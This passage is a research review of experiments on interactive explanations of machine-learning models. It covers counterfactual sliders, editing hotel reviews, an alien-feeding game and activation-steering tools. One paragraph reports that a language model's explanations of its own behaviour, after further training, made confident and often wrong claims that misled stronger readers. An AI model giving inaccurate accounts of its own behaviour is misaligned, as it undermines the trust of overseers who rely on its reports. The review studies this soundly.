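The 64 participants were students of technical subjects in Karlsruhe, Germany. They had 30 minutes to explore the predictions of a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. Each case had six values with meaningless labels, A to F, so participants couldn't rely on what they knew about subjects like loans or houses. F was the outcome, either 0 or 1, and it depended on A, B and C. D and E were related to each other but had no effect on F.

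Participants could choose among ten cases, and the model predicted 0 for all of them. Each click on a button produced a set of ten counterfactual examples for which the model predicted 1, with a dash for every feature that stayed the same. To find these examples, a program altered and recombined candidates at random and kept the ones with the lowest loss:

loss = penalty + Σ wᵢ × |cᵢ − xᵢ| / rangeᵢ

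Here x is the original case, c is a candidate example and rangeᵢ is the span of values that feature i can take. The penalty is 100 if the model's prediction stays the same and 0 if it changes. The sliders set the weights wᵢ, which determine how heavily a change to each feature counts against a candidate.

For example, suppose A runs from 0 to 100, B runs from 0 to 20, and either raising A by 20 or raising B by 5 would change the prediction. With both weights at 1, the weighted change is 0.2 for A and 0.25 for B, so the program changes A. If a user doubles A's weight, its weighted change becomes 0.4 and the program changes B instead. Excluding A from the search would have the same result.

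In the fixed group, all weights stayed at 1 and no feature could be excluded. In the randomised group, the system picked new slider positions at every click, with a 15% chance of excluding each feature. In the user-controlled group, participants moved the sliders themselves. The paper describes a higher slider setting both as protecting a feature from change and as making it easier to change. It isn't clear which description participants received. If it was the wrong one, their sliders did the opposite of what they intended.

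### What participants did and what they learned

The quiz asked which features influenced F, what the model would predict for three new cases, and which change would be most likely to reverse its prediction in two others. These are the average results:

| | Fixed | Randomised | User-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective understanding (of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Self-reported understanding (1–7) | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
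| Frustration | 9.27 | 7.90 | 12.76 |
| Mental demand | 10.09 | 12.43 | 14.61 |
| Cases selected plus sets requested | 62.55 | 98.62 | 124.14 |
| Seconds per selected case | 64.71 | 114.09 | 51.79 |
| Share of features excluded | – | 0.14 | 0.33 |

Kölmel and colleagues expected the randomised group to understand the model best, because it got varied examples without having to operate sliders. But quiz scores did not differ significantly between groups, overall or on any of the three parts. Users who controlled the sliders explored the most and were the most frustrated.

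Participants who could change the search settings rated their own understanding significantly lower than the fixed group did. Kölmel and colleagues suggest that participants with less control overestimated what they knew. Another possible explanation is that the question was ambiguous. Participants were asked whether they understood "how the application's algorithm works", which could mean the random forest or the program that searched for examples. After struggling with the search settings for half an hour, people had good reason to feel unsure about the search program, even if they understood the random forest as well as the fixed group did.

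Users may also have had more than one reason for excluding features. Those in control excluded an average of about 1.7 of the five features per request, compared with 0.7 under the random settings. Kölmel and colleagues think they were trying to keep the task manageable, but excluding features can also be a good test. If someone excludes A, B and C, the program can change only D and E, and it should usually fail and show an error message. That failure would be strong evidence that D and E don't matter. The random settings would exclude A, B and C together only about once in 300 clicks (0.15³), so most people in the randomised group would never have seen this result. The number of exclusions doesn't show whether users were simplifying the task or testing features, but a record of which features they excluded together might.

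### How much the missing difference can carry

The paper doesn't list the group sizes, but the averages imply 22 people in the fixed group and 21 in each of the others. With the standard deviations of the quiz scores, 1.36 for the fixed group and 1.66 for the user-controlled group, this gives an approximate 95% interval for the effect of control:

difference = 7.43 − 7.73 = −0.30

standard error = √(1.66²/21 + 1.36²/22) ≈ 0.46

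interval = −0.30 ± 2.02 × 0.46, or about −1.2 to +0.6

The data are therefore compatible with user control lowering scores by more than a point, having no effect, or raising them by about half a point. They count against a large gain, such as the one in the admissions study by Cheng and colleagues, where sliders added 1.76 questions out of 12 when there was no chart, or about 1.5 points on this quiz. The interval for user-controlled minus randomised is similar, at about −1.3 to +0.8.

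Kölmel and colleagues describe the scores as high in all groups and suggest that control could add little because the model was so simple. But if each of the five features counted as one yes-or-no answer, guessing would earn about 4.7 points, so the groups scored only a little over halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

The fixed examples may also have been unusually easy to learn from. Changing D or E adds to the loss without helping to change the prediction, so a good search should mostly leave them unchanged. A participant could notice the dashes in those two columns and conclude, correctly, that D and E didn't matter. Moving the sliders could hide this pattern. When D's weight is close to 0, changing D adds almost nothing to the loss, so the program may change it, and a participant might mistake that change for a sign that D affects the outcome.

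A more basic limit is that participants could only influence which successful examples the program showed them. The result is therefore weak evidence about tools like the What-If Tool, where users can also learn from edits that have no effect.

The groups also had equal access to examples but viewed different numbers of them. The paper reports the average combined number of cases and sets that participants requested, and the ratio between the two. These figures imply that participants viewed roughly 31 sets in the fixed group, 72 in the randomised group and 76 in the user-controlled group. The user-controlled group saw more than twice as many sets as the fixed group but scored no higher. The comparison with the randomised group is fairer because its participants saw about as many sets and also got varied settings.

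Even that comparison is not a yoked control, because the randomised group saw results for random settings rather than for the sets that users in control had requested. Its members requested the most sets per case and spent the longest on each one. Kölmel and colleagues suggest that they may have been looking for a logic behind the settings. Like the fixed group, they also decided which case to examine and when to move on. Yoked learners in the experiments with coloured lights had none of these choices, and they learned less than the people whose tests they saw. The two results don't conflict, because Kölmel and colleagues tested whether one more kind of control helps people who already have several.

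### Adding information without adding control

Röber and colleagues varied the content of an explanation without giving any participant control over it. In their experiment, 236 participants first estimated the prices of 20 Dutch houses. The model was a random forest that predicted house prices from ten features. The counterfactual explanations showed how a house would have to differ for the model to predict a price 50,000 lower, and the ranges generally covered a tenth of each feature's full span.

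Compared with no explanation, ranges reduced the size of participants' errors by 0.164 standard deviations, single examples by 0.123 and importance scores by 0.097. These figures are based on errors transformed to make their distribution more regular. All groups took about 25 minutes, so extra time probably doesn't explain the differences.

Only the ranges had a statistically significant effect, but they did better than single examples by just 0.04. The p-values imply a standard error of about 0.07 for each effect, so ranges may be slightly better, or the two may be equally good.

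The ranges may also have reduced errors by making people trust the model more. With the model's prediction on the screen, participants could reduce their errors just by moving their estimates closer to it. Later in the experiment, they chose between making an estimate themselves and leaving it to the AI. When all the features were visible, people who had seen ranges chose the AI significantly more often than people who had seen no explanation. Participants in general made larger errors when they relied on themselves. Greater trust would also explain why the ranges did not help people predict the model's output for a new house.

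A study of loan decisions provides stronger evidence that information matters. In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave 252 people explanations of why a model had rejected an application. Half saw single values, such as an income of $854, and half saw ranges, such as $412 to $1,013. The model would approve any application that fell within all the ranges.

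People with ranges answered 9.24 of 12 questions correctly, compared with 5.46 for people with single values. Guessing would get about four right. The ranges helped with all three kinds of question: which change would get an application approved, whether a new application would succeed, and which feature of an approved application was closest to causing a rejection. Scores did not clearly differ between explanations shown as a table, a sentence or a set of number lines, although people with number lines finished about two minutes faster than people with sentences.

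The explanation stayed on the screen during the test, so the scores mainly measure how well people could use it, not what they remembered or could apply to distant cases. In their comments, 59 of the 127 people with ranges described checking whether values fell inside them, and 45 of the 125 with single values described judging how close an application was to the example. Closeness is an unreliable guide because an application near the example can fall on the wrong side of the model's cut-off, and a distant one can succeed. A user with sliders could have tested the nearby application directly, but a range made that test unnecessary.

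Control over the search settings made no clear difference in the experiment by Kölmel and colleagues. Ranges helped even without any control, a great deal in the study by VanNostrand and colleagues and slightly in the one by Röber and colleagues. This suggests that much of what people gain from sliders could come from the extra information. The inference is tentative because the studies used different models and tests, and none of them varied both information and control. A direct test would give people either ranges or single examples and let half of each group run their own edits.

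### The same information, but only on request

One experiment suggests the opposite. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) studied a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Interactive users clicked on ready-made questions, such as which features mattered most or what would happen if one feature changed, and read the answers in a chat window. Static users got a report containing all of those answers. The interactive group therefore had no extra information and probably read less.

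Before seeing any explanations, the two groups were about equally good at guessing the model's predictions. Afterwards, the interactive group was significantly better (p = 0.004). The reported statistic implies that a randomly chosen interactive user would score higher than a randomly chosen user from the other group about 65% of the time. The groups' ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly.

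The analysis covers only 107 of the 200 people recruited, which weakens the result. Among other checks, the researchers removed participants who justified their final answers with "Work Life Balance", an irrelevant feature that the explanations always ranked last. Since this check depended partly on what people had learned, it could have removed different kinds of people from the two groups. The interactive group also did no better than the other group at predicting the output for a slightly altered case right after each explanation.

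If the benefit is real, it may have come from pacing. A long report is easy to skim, while a chat window shows one answer at a time. Showing users of the static report the same answers one at a time, in a fixed order, would test whether choosing the questions matters. It may matter, since the people who improved most usually asked which features were most important before asking what would happen if one of them changed, while those who improved least were more likely to start by asking about single changes. But each of these groups had only 15 people, and those who improved most may simply have been more careful.

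Two smaller studies also kept the model and the basic explanations the same for everyone. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, gave 42 people the same charts of a model that predicted bicycle rentals. Some could ask a chatbot questions, and others had a fixed list of questions and answers. The researchers removed both kinds of help before the test, so participants had to rely on what they had learned. The groups did not differ in predicting rentals accurately, understanding the model or spotting its errors. But neither group used the help much, which limited what the chatbot could teach. Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, compared a chat interface with a dashboard that offered the same what-if tool and other explanations. Their five participants saw advantages in each,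 but five people are too few to show a difference in understanding.

Outside the laboratory, people often want control because it gets them information that nobody thought to give them. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), some participants searched for video clips of an AI agent in situations they thought might change its behaviour, while others watched clips that a program had selected. Six of the eight people who could search adjusted their confidence to fit what they had seen. Everyone who couldn't search complained of lacking control, and four said they had trouble testing their ideas. The two groups saw different clips, so the study can't separate control from information. But a designer who wanted to give everyone the useful clips in advance would have had to guess what each person suspected.

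## Experiments in which every participant can choose inputs

In some experiments, every participant can change the model's inputs, and the groups differ only in the explanation that comes with the results. One group gets no explanation, which shows how far people get by testing alone and provides a baseline for measuring what an explanation adds. With the right explanation, people got better at pushing the output in the direction they wanted, but many of them still could not predict what the model would do with a new input or say which features mattered.

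### Editing hotel reviews

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, used a real version of the invented review classifier. Their 173 online participants worked with models trained to label hotel reviews as genuine or fake. One was a linear model, which adds up a weight for each word, and the other was BERT, a language model Google released in 2018 that is tiny by current standards. The linear model labelled 87.8% of reviews correctly and BERT 89.8%. People get only about 60% right, so participants could not rely much on their own sense of what a fake review looks like.

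Each participant worked through 30 reviews in about 90 minutes. For each one, they guessed the model's label, then saw the label and the model's confidence in it. They then had up to three minutes to edit the review to lower the confidence or, ideally, flip the label. The display updated as they typed. The rules prohibited edits that changed the guest's experience. A participant could change "My husband and I" to "We" but could not invent rude staff, so nobody could test whether complaints made a review look fake.

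During the 20 training reviews, some groups also saw an explanation, usually highlighted words. The other ten reviews were test rounds, one after every two training reviews. In these rounds, participants saw no explanations but still saw how the model responded to their edits.

People made an average of 7.5 edits per review, so they saw the model's output for about 225 different texts. Yet those who worked with BERT and had no explanation guessed its label correctly only 57.1% of the time, when chance is about 50%. None of the explanations reliably improved on this. The best group reached 60.5%, and the 95% interval for its advantage ran from −2.0 to 8.8 points. Even with the linear model, people who saw the actual weights during training scored 54.5%, and those who did not scored 53.1%.

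The experiment can't show how much 225 tests teach people about a model, because it had no group barred from testing. People who only read the reviews and their labels might also have scored 57%, or they might have scored 50%, in which case testing would account for the whole difference. The accuracy figure also pools the guesses from all 30 reviews, including the first, which participants guessed before they had tested anything, so it would dilute any improvement towards the end.

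The payments may also have mattered, because participants earned a bonus of 20 cents for each label they flipped and 10 cents for each correct guess. This gave them more reason to look for words that changed the model's confidence than to work out how it judged a whole review.

### Lowering the model's confidence

Explanations made more difference to editing than to guessing. These are the results for BERT:

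| Help during training | Labels guessed correctly | Confidence lowered in training (points) | Confidence lowered in test rounds (points) | Labels flipped in test rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 10.7 | 9.2 | 12.4% |
| LIME highlights | 56.4% | 10.2 | 6.1 | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients highlights | 56.6% | 16.5 | 10.4 | 13.6% |
| Highlights from an imitating model | 60.5% | 22.6 | 14.9 | 21.3% |
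| The same highlights and a list of cue words | 55.7% | 29.9 | 23.6 | 31.6% |

LIME and integrated gradients are standard ways to compute feature attributions. LIME makes many small changes to one review, records BERT's outputs and fits a simple additive model to them. Integrated gradients adds up how sensitive the output is to each word along a path from a neutral starting input to the actual review. Integrated gradients helped people lower BERT's confidence while the highlights were on the screen, but neither method helped once the highlights were gone.

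The explanation that worked best came from a linear model trained to imitate BERT. Arora and colleagues collected about 13,700 more hotel reviews, had BERT label them and trained the linear model on those labels. They gave one group the 20 words that counted most towards each label, along with highlights based on the linear model's weights. In test rounds, this group lowered BERT's confidence by 23.6 points, compared with 9.2 for people who had never had an explanation. The 95% interval for the difference is 8.7 to 19.9 points. The linear model's highlights may also have helped without the word list, but the evidence is borderline.

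The list has two advantages over highlights. It is the same for every review, so people can learn it, and it suggests words to add, while highlights only mark words already in the review. In the test rounds, 18.2% of insertions and 17.3% of deletions still involved cue words, but participants were working online, so some may have kept a copy of the list rather than remembered it.

With the linear model, the help mostly disappeared when the highlights were removed. In training, people who saw the weights flipped 36.7% of labels and people without them flipped 8.2%. In test rounds, the figures were 16.0% and 15.0%. The group that had seen the weights still lowered the model's confidence by about 3 points more. The paper's text reports this difference as significant, but the interval in its table runs from −0.2 to 6.0, which includes zero.

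### Knowing a lever without being able to predict

Arora and colleagues suggest that people can learn a few associations between edits and outputs, for example that deleting "my" makes a review look less fake, without understanding how all the factors combine.

Participants then know how much a word changes the score but not what the score was before the change, which is enough for editing but not for predicting. Suppose a linear model calls a review fake when its word weights add up to more than 0, and "my" has a weight of 2. If two reviews contain "my", one with a total of −3 (genuine) and the other with a total of 3 (fake), deleting "my" lowers both totals by 2, as the user expects. But a user who predicts "fake" whenever they see "my" will be wrong about the first review. The editing task doesn't require people to work out the total, because the screen already shows the label when they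 start editing.

A rough calculation shows how little a few levers help with prediction. Suppose the words a user knows about account for a share s of the variation in the total, the rest varies independently, both follow a bell curve and half of all reviews come out fake. A user who adds up the known words perfectly and guesses from them will be right with probability

P = ½ + arcsin(√s) / π

If the known words account for 10% of the variation, the user is right 60% of the time, and if they account for 50%, the user is right 75% of the time. An accuracy of 57% means the known words account for only about 5%. The real participants surely didn't add up weights like this, but the formula shows that useful knowledge of some words can barely raise accuracy in a prediction test.

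The imitating model's weights contained enough information for good predictions, since a computer that applied all of them matched BERT's label on 88.2% of the extra reviews. But a person would have to remember thousands of weights and add them up for a whole review, which may explain why the group with the cue words guessed no better than anyone else.

The test rounds also overstate how many levers people had memorised, because someone who remembered nothing could still find levers by trying words for three minutes and watching the confidence. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) used a stricter task. Participants predicted an AI system's output and also tried to reverse it by moving one slider as little as possible. They did not see how the system responded to the edited case, so they could not find a lever by trial and error.

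People can also predict well without being able to state the rule. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) asked participants, who could not choose inputs, to predict an AI's outputs and then describe its rule. Among people who had seen fully correct explanations, 23 predicted at least 80% of outputs correctly, but only 12 of them described the rule correctly, while nine described a wrong rule and two reported no pattern. In another group, where 85% of the explanations were correct, 17 people described the rule correctly, but only eight of them predicted at least 80% of outputs. Some of these mismatches may be noise, since the researchers had to judge very short answers.

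Popowski and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, found a closer link between describing an algorithm correctly and predicting what it does. Participants whose account of an algorithm fully matched its real objective predicted 97.5% of its behaviour, so people could usually apply the right idea once they had it. But only 133 of 1,250 people had an account that matched well or completely, and nearly all of them were working with algorithms chosen to have a compact rule that comes easily to mind. BERT's treatment of hotel reviews has no such rule, so people who find something true about it still have most of its behaviour left to work out.

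### Where the edits fell

Explanations also changed what people tested. Arora and colleagues counted how often participants edited the 20% of words with the strongest highlights. These words received about 40% of all edits, compared with the 20% expected if people had edited at random. Depending on the kind of highlight, they received 32% to 40% of deletions and 42% to 49% of substitutions.

Random editing is a weak baseline, because few people would replace "the" or "was" anyway. A better comparison would be with participants who edited the same reviews without highlights. The counts also don't distinguish participants who followed a highlight from those who were trying to confirm a hunch that the highlight happened to fit.

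In the first substitution of an edit, participants chose LIME's top words 67.2% of the time, the highest rate for any explanation method. But edits to those words lowered BERT's confidence less than edits to words highlighted by integrated gradients or the imitating model. A poor explanation could therefore do harm by leading people to use up their tests on words that hardly matter. The LIME group did score lower in test rounds than the group without explanations (6.1 points versus 9.2), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

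### Feeding aliens

People bring expectations about hotels and liars to hotel reviews. *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) avoided this problem with a game about feeding aliens, which nobody has experience of. Players choose how many leaves, from zero to six, to feed a pack of aliens from each of five plants. A model predicts how much the pack grows or shrinks. Players make 12 choices and try to end up with as many aliens as possible.

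After every second choice, all players saw a summary of their last two diets and the results. Half of them also saw a counterfactual explanation for each diet, which was a slightly different diet that would have done better.

In the first experiment, growth rose with the amount of plant 2, up to five leaves, but only if the diet had one or two leaves of plant 4 and at least four of plant 5. The second experiment used the same rule without the condition on plant 5. Both rules contain an interaction like the one between savings and employment in the loan model, so a player who adds plant 2 to a diet that doesn't meet the conditions sees no benefit.

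Under the first rule, none of the 19 players who tested diets without counterfactuals had grown their pack beyond two aliens, the lowest number the game allows, by round 12. This may be because suitable diets are rare. Of the 7⁵ = 16,807 possible diets, only 6 in 49 meet the conditions on plants 4 and 5. A player choosing at random would meet them in about 1.5 of the 12 rounds, and about one such player in five would never meet them. Under the second rule, 2 diets in 7 meet the condition, so a player choosing at random would meet it in about 3.4 of the 12 rounds. Some players without counterfactuals did improve under this rule.

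Players with counterfactuals did much better under both rules. A later experiment, *For Better or Worse* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2023), used the second rule again with larger groups. In this table, the effect size is the difference in pack size in standard deviations, and the last column gives the number of correct answers about which plants mattered:

| Experiment | Players without and with counterfactuals | Effect on pack size | Correct answers, without and with |
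|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, first rule | 19 and 20 | At least 1.71 from round 9 | 1.90 and 3.00 of 5 |
| 2022, second rule | 21 and 22 | At least 1.47 from round 5 | 3.00 and 3.18 of 5 |
| 2023, second rule | 40 and 39 | At least 1.07 from round 4 | 6.70 and 6.62 of 10 |

The gain in pack size is large every time, but the gain in stated knowledge appears only under the first rule. This may be partly because a player can copy the suggested diet, or move towards it, and get more aliens without understanding why it works. The counterfactuals also gave players information about diets they had not tried, so the players' advantage doesn't show that an explanation is better than an equal number of additional tests.

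The knowledge scores are also hard to interpret. They seem to count an unticked plant as an answer of "not relevant". If so, someone who ticked nothing would score 2 under the first rule and 3 under the second, almost exactly what players without counterfactuals averaged. The scores also obscure a real difference between the groups. Under the second rule, every player with counterfactuals ticked plant 2, compared with 57% of the others. That should have given them an average of at least 4, but they averaged 3.18, so they must also have ticked nearly one irrelevant plant each, or more. The analysis of the 2023 experiment left out players who answered "I do not know". Many of them had no counterfactuals, so leaving them out probably raised that group's average.

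### Better examples, worse examples and close ones

The 2023 experiment had two more groups. One saw only diets that would have done worse, and the other saw one better and one worse diet each time. Players who saw only worse diets did no better than players who saw no counterfactuals. The mixed group outperformed players without counterfactuals by at least 1.14 standard deviations over the last five rounds.

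A worse diet can be just as informative about the model. For example, if removing a leaf of plant 2 would have slowed growth, plant 2 matters. But the player has to infer this and then work out what to do instead, while a better diet is ready to use. Kuhl and colleagues attribute the difference to motivation, arguing that advice on how to improve fits the goal of the game. A simpler explanation is that players copied the better diets, though both could be true. Players shown better diets also scored significantly higher on the questions about plants (6.62 out of 10, against 5.24 for those shown worse diets), so they may have learned something from the diets as well.

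*Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) gives a clearer example of players doing better without knowing the rule better. All 74 players in the analysis got counterfactuals. Some saw the closest diet that would have done better, and others saw only diets from the model's training data, which tended to be further from what they had chosen. Players shown the closest diets had larger packs in the last round, by 1.10 standard deviations. Yet when asked which of the five plants were relevant, they judged 2.85 correctly, compared with 3.21 in the other group, though this difference was not significant. Growth multiplied the pack in this version of the game, so a few successful players could have pulled up the average. For this reason, the designers later changed the game to add or subtract aliens.

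Kuhl and colleagues suggest that their counterfactuals worked because players could act on them in repeated rounds. They contrast this with an earlier study by Lim, Dey and Avrahami, in which people read a series of explanations before a separate test and what-if explanations did not help. The idea is plausible, but the Alien Zoo experiments can't test it because every player chose diets in repeated rounds. Choosing diets was not enough by itself, at least under the first rule. A fair test would add yoked players, who would see another player's rounds before feeding a pack themselves.

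### Help after a failed attempt

In *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust*, Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues (2025) adapted the game so that players could influence the explanations. Players chose plants within a budget to improve one alien's health. When a choice failed, players in two of the three groups could press a "Help" button to get a counterfactual based on the plants they had selected. One group's counterfactuals came from DiCE, the program that generates several varied examples, and the other's came from UFCE, a newer program that looks for nearby solutions within limits set by the user.

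Of 101 participants, 70 provided usable data: 24 without help, 26 with DiCE and 20 with UFCE. Players with DiCE (p = 0.037) and players with UFCE (p = 0.000002) scored higher than those without help, and UFCE players scored higher than DiCE players. Both groups with help were also better at identifying the plants that mattered, with no clear difference between them. Judging by the test statistics, group membership accounts for about 34% of the variation in players' ranking by score, but only about 12% in their ranking by knowledge of the plants.

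The scores are weak evidence of learning, because players who received suggestions could use them to complete the task, while the others had no help after a failure. The answers about plants are better evidence. Suffian and colleagues warn against concluding that players had built a full mental model of the system. Their study was also too small to detect medium-sized effects reliably. It had an estimated 65% chance of finding one even before they excluded 16 of the 86 people who had finished. Attention checks removed eight of the 36 DiCE players but only two of the 23 UFCE players, which could have affected the comparison between the two programs.

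### Recent experiments and language models

Some newer studies let people choose inputs but measure something other than understanding. In *Trust in Transparency* (2025), participants submitted ten loan applications they had made up and got different kinds of explanation along the way, including one that answered their questions. The study examined how people perceived the system, so it doesn't show whether their applications taught them how it made decisions.

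Experiments with language models have tested prediction more directly, but with fixed questions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested whether a language model's explanations of its own answers help people and AI judges predict its behaviour. The researchers, not the participants, produced the altered questions, and they compared several methods of generating them.

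*Would this change your answer?* (2026) used AI models as the readers, from the small Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8. They read a transcript of another model's unusual behaviour or mistake and predicted how changes to the prompt would affect it. The other model's own explanation did not improve their predictions. After further training, its explanations helped the weaker readers but misled the stronger ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific and often wrong claims about what would change the behaviour. A person with access to the model could check such a claim by making the change and running the prompt several times. Researchers have yet to test how often people would think to do this and whether they would then predict the model better.

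## Interfaces for editing a model's internal activations

In nearly all the experiments so far, people changed a model's inputs. Other tools let them change its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. Most activations have no labels, so a tool has to find something in them that a person can recognise before it can offer useful sliders.

### Turning activations into named components

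A single activation usually makes a poor slider, because it may respond to several unrelated things, such as ducks and the colour yellow. Many tools therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations at one point in the model as a weighted sum of fixed directions:

x = Σ aⱼvⱼ + b + error

Here x is the list of activations for one input. Each direction vⱼ is a list of the same length and is the same for every input. The weight aⱼ measures how strongly component j is present in this input, b is a constant, and the error is the part of x that the sum does not reproduce.

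Suppose an invented vision model has only two activations, which are 3.8 and 2.4 for a certain photograph. If the direction (1, 0) stands for "hospital" and (0.6, 0.8) for "woman", then weights of 2 and 3 reproduce the activations exactly, with b and the error at zero:

2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.8, 2.4)

Removing "woman" leaves the activations at (2, 0). Both activations change, so a user who could only adjust one at a time would have trouble making this edit.

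Real autoencoders have many more components than activations. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses autoencoders that turn 2,304 activations from a small Google language model into 16,384 components. Training adjusts the directions to reproduce the activations well while keeping nearly all the weights at zero for any one input. This makes each component more likely to respond to one recognisable thing, but doesn't guarantee it.

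The training doesn't name the components either. ConceptViz labels each component with a description that a language model wrote after reading passages in which the component was highly active. SemanticLens, a web tool for vision models, compares the pictures that most activate a component with a list of text labels. In both cases the label is a guess about what activates the component, and it doesn't establish how the component affects the output.

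### Two kinds of edit

Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, added sliders to SemanticLens that rescale one component at a time:

a′ = a(1 + m)

The slider sets m to a value between −1 and 1. In one example, a component labelled "woman" has an activation of 3.3 for a picture of a person at work. Setting m to −1 removes the component, −0.5 reduces its activation to 1.65, and 1 doubles it to 6.6. The tool then reruns the rest of the model and shows the new prediction.

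Before touching the slider, the user sees an attribution for each component, which is the activation multiplied by how steeply the score for a label rises with it:

attribution = a × ∂y/∂a

For "woman" the attribution is 7.1, so the slope is 7.1 / 3.3, or about 2.15 points per unit of activation. If the slope stayed the same down to 0, removing the component would lower the score by 7.1. The slope may be different at 1 or 0 than at 3.3, so users can test the estimate by moving the slider.

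The other common edit adds a direction to the activations:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the list of activations, v is the direction and α is the strength. Both edits are forms of steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs to alter its output. Rescaling a component amounts to adding its direction with a strength of a × m, so removing "woman" from the picture subtracts 3.3v.

The two edits differ when a component is absent. The SemanticLens slider multiplies a component's activation, so if "woman" has an activation of 0 in a picture of a male doctor, the slider has no effect at any setting. A user who wants to know whether adding "woman" would turn the doctor into a nurse needs the second kind of edit.

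The direction can also be computed without an autoencoder. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) ran thousands of labelled internet comments through a language model. The direction for each emotion was the average of the activations for comments expressing it minus the average for the others. The writing tool in Mallavarapu and Gu's *DimSteer* (2026) generates 30 replies to the user's prompt, finds up to three directions along which the activations vary most, and only then has another language model name the sliders. For a prompt about a thunderstorm, the names were "Vividness", "Sensory" and "Dissonance".

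### What people can use now

Anyone can edit a model's activations in a browser on Neuronpedia, an open-source site founded by the engineer Johnny Lin. Users can search more than 50 million components and other directions by description or by running their own text through a model. Each component has a page with the passages that activate it most and a box for testing new text. On the steering page, users can strengthen or weaken components or supply their own direction. They can also set the strength, the random seed and the temperature, which controls how much the model's replies vary by chance. The models on the site include Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Editing activations requires access to a model's internals, so tools like this work with openly released models but not the strongest commercial ones.

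The site also draws circuit graphs, which trace the steps a model takes from a prompt to its next word. An August 2025 post in Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced steering for these graphs. Recent additions rely less on sparse autoencoders, and one translates activations into text. The latest update, from October 2026, includes a research interface made with the MIT Media Lab.

Google supplies many of the components for its Gemma models. *Gemma Scope* provides sparse autoencoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, with a tutorial on viewing components and using them to change the model's behaviour. But in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the Google DeepMind team that made the autoencoders says it has given fundamental research on such tools a lower priority.

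ConceptViz, whose code is public, helps users find the right component to edit. The user types a concept, and the program ranks the model's 26 layers by how many matching components they have. It also draws the components as a map and shows what activates each one. The user can then try new text and compare the model's output at several steering strengths.

In a demonstration by Li and colleagues, an expert searches for components related to plants and finds one described as "references to plants and plant-related topics". One passage that strongly activates it is about a factory, so the component responds at least partly to the word "plant". The expert then has the model continue a sentence about a beautiful garden, and finds that strengthening the component produces more mentions of plants and weakening it produces fewer. This confirms that the component can affect writing about plants,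 as one would expect in a sentence about a garden. A sentence about a power plant would have better tested whether the component represents vegetation or just the word.

### Eight practitioners correct two faults

Labarta and colleagues studied how people reason with such sliders. They interviewed eight machine-learning researchers and engineers, seven of whom had never used steering, while each worked on two faults in CLIP, a vision model that matches pictures with written labels. The first fault was that words written over a picture could override what it showed. The second was a gender bias, in which replacing a man in a picture with a woman shifted the model's predictions towards lower-status jobs.

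For each fault, participants first saw only the attributions, the labels and example pictures for each component. Once participants had an idea of the cause or stopped making progress, the researchers turned on the sliders. Participants thought aloud during the sessions, which lasted about 40 minutes.

All eight participants corrected both faults, taking an average of 2.1 attempts for the first and 1.5 for the second. One participant never recognised that the written words were the problem but still got the right label on the fourth attempt by moving sliders and watching what happened. Correcting a prediction therefore doesn't show that someone understands it. Similarly, participants in the hotel review study could flip a label without being able to predict one.

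Most participants did form ideas about causes, though. Six stated an explanation before testing it, for example that a certain concept "should be less important" and that the label would then change to "CEO". Once they had the sliders, six based their trust in the explanations on how the model responded. Five pointed out limits to their conclusions without being asked, although one of them had also overconfidently called a successful correction "a proof for the hypothesis".

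Seven of the eight participants tested their ideas by suppressing components they suspected, and two by amplifying components that supported the right answer. The one who did both first turned down the components for text, which cut "zebra" from 72% to 11%, and then turned up the components for bananas until "banana" reached 80%.

Labarta and colleagues suggest that the interface encouraged suppression because it ranked components by how much they contributed to the wrong prediction. The slider may also have encouraged it, since it can remove an active component completely but can at most double it, and can't add a missing one. Suppression was also a natural way to run a positive test, because participants who blamed a component expected the label to change when they removed it. The study can't separate these reasons. Giving some participants a list ranked by support for the correct label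 would show how much the order matters.

Only one participant understood that the slider multiplied the component's activation. Four thought it adjusted the model's weights, and one thought it fine-tuned the model (trained it further). Changing the weights would affect every later picture, while the slider affects only the current run, so someone who confused the two might think they had repaired the model when they had only corrected one prediction. Three participants did warn that a correction to one picture might not carry over to others.

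The study provides little evidence about whether the sliders improved anyone's beliefs. Participants always got the sliders after studying the same pictures and explanations, so some of the change in their reasoning may have come from practice. The gender task always came after the text task, which could explain why it took fewer attempts. Both faults were also easy to see. Seven of the eight participants recognised the first and all eight recognised the second, and most seem to have done so before they could move a slider. One participant asked for a task where they "genuinely could not figure it out on their own".

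The study also had no comparison group. A useful one would have been people who could edit the pictures, since covering the written word is a simple, direct test of whether it caused the mistake. Even with that group, the researchers would have needed to ask both groups to predict the model's output for new pictures. Labarta and colleagues present the work as an exploration of how people reason, and it is more informative about that than about learning.

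### Rebuilding a picture with unlabelled sliders

An older experiment, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021), measured more directly how well people could use internal controls. It used models that produce a picture or a curve from a few internal numbers, called latent dimensions. Participants saw a starting picture and a target, and had to move unlabelled sliders for these dimensions until the two were nearly the same. They could skip a target after 30 seconds.

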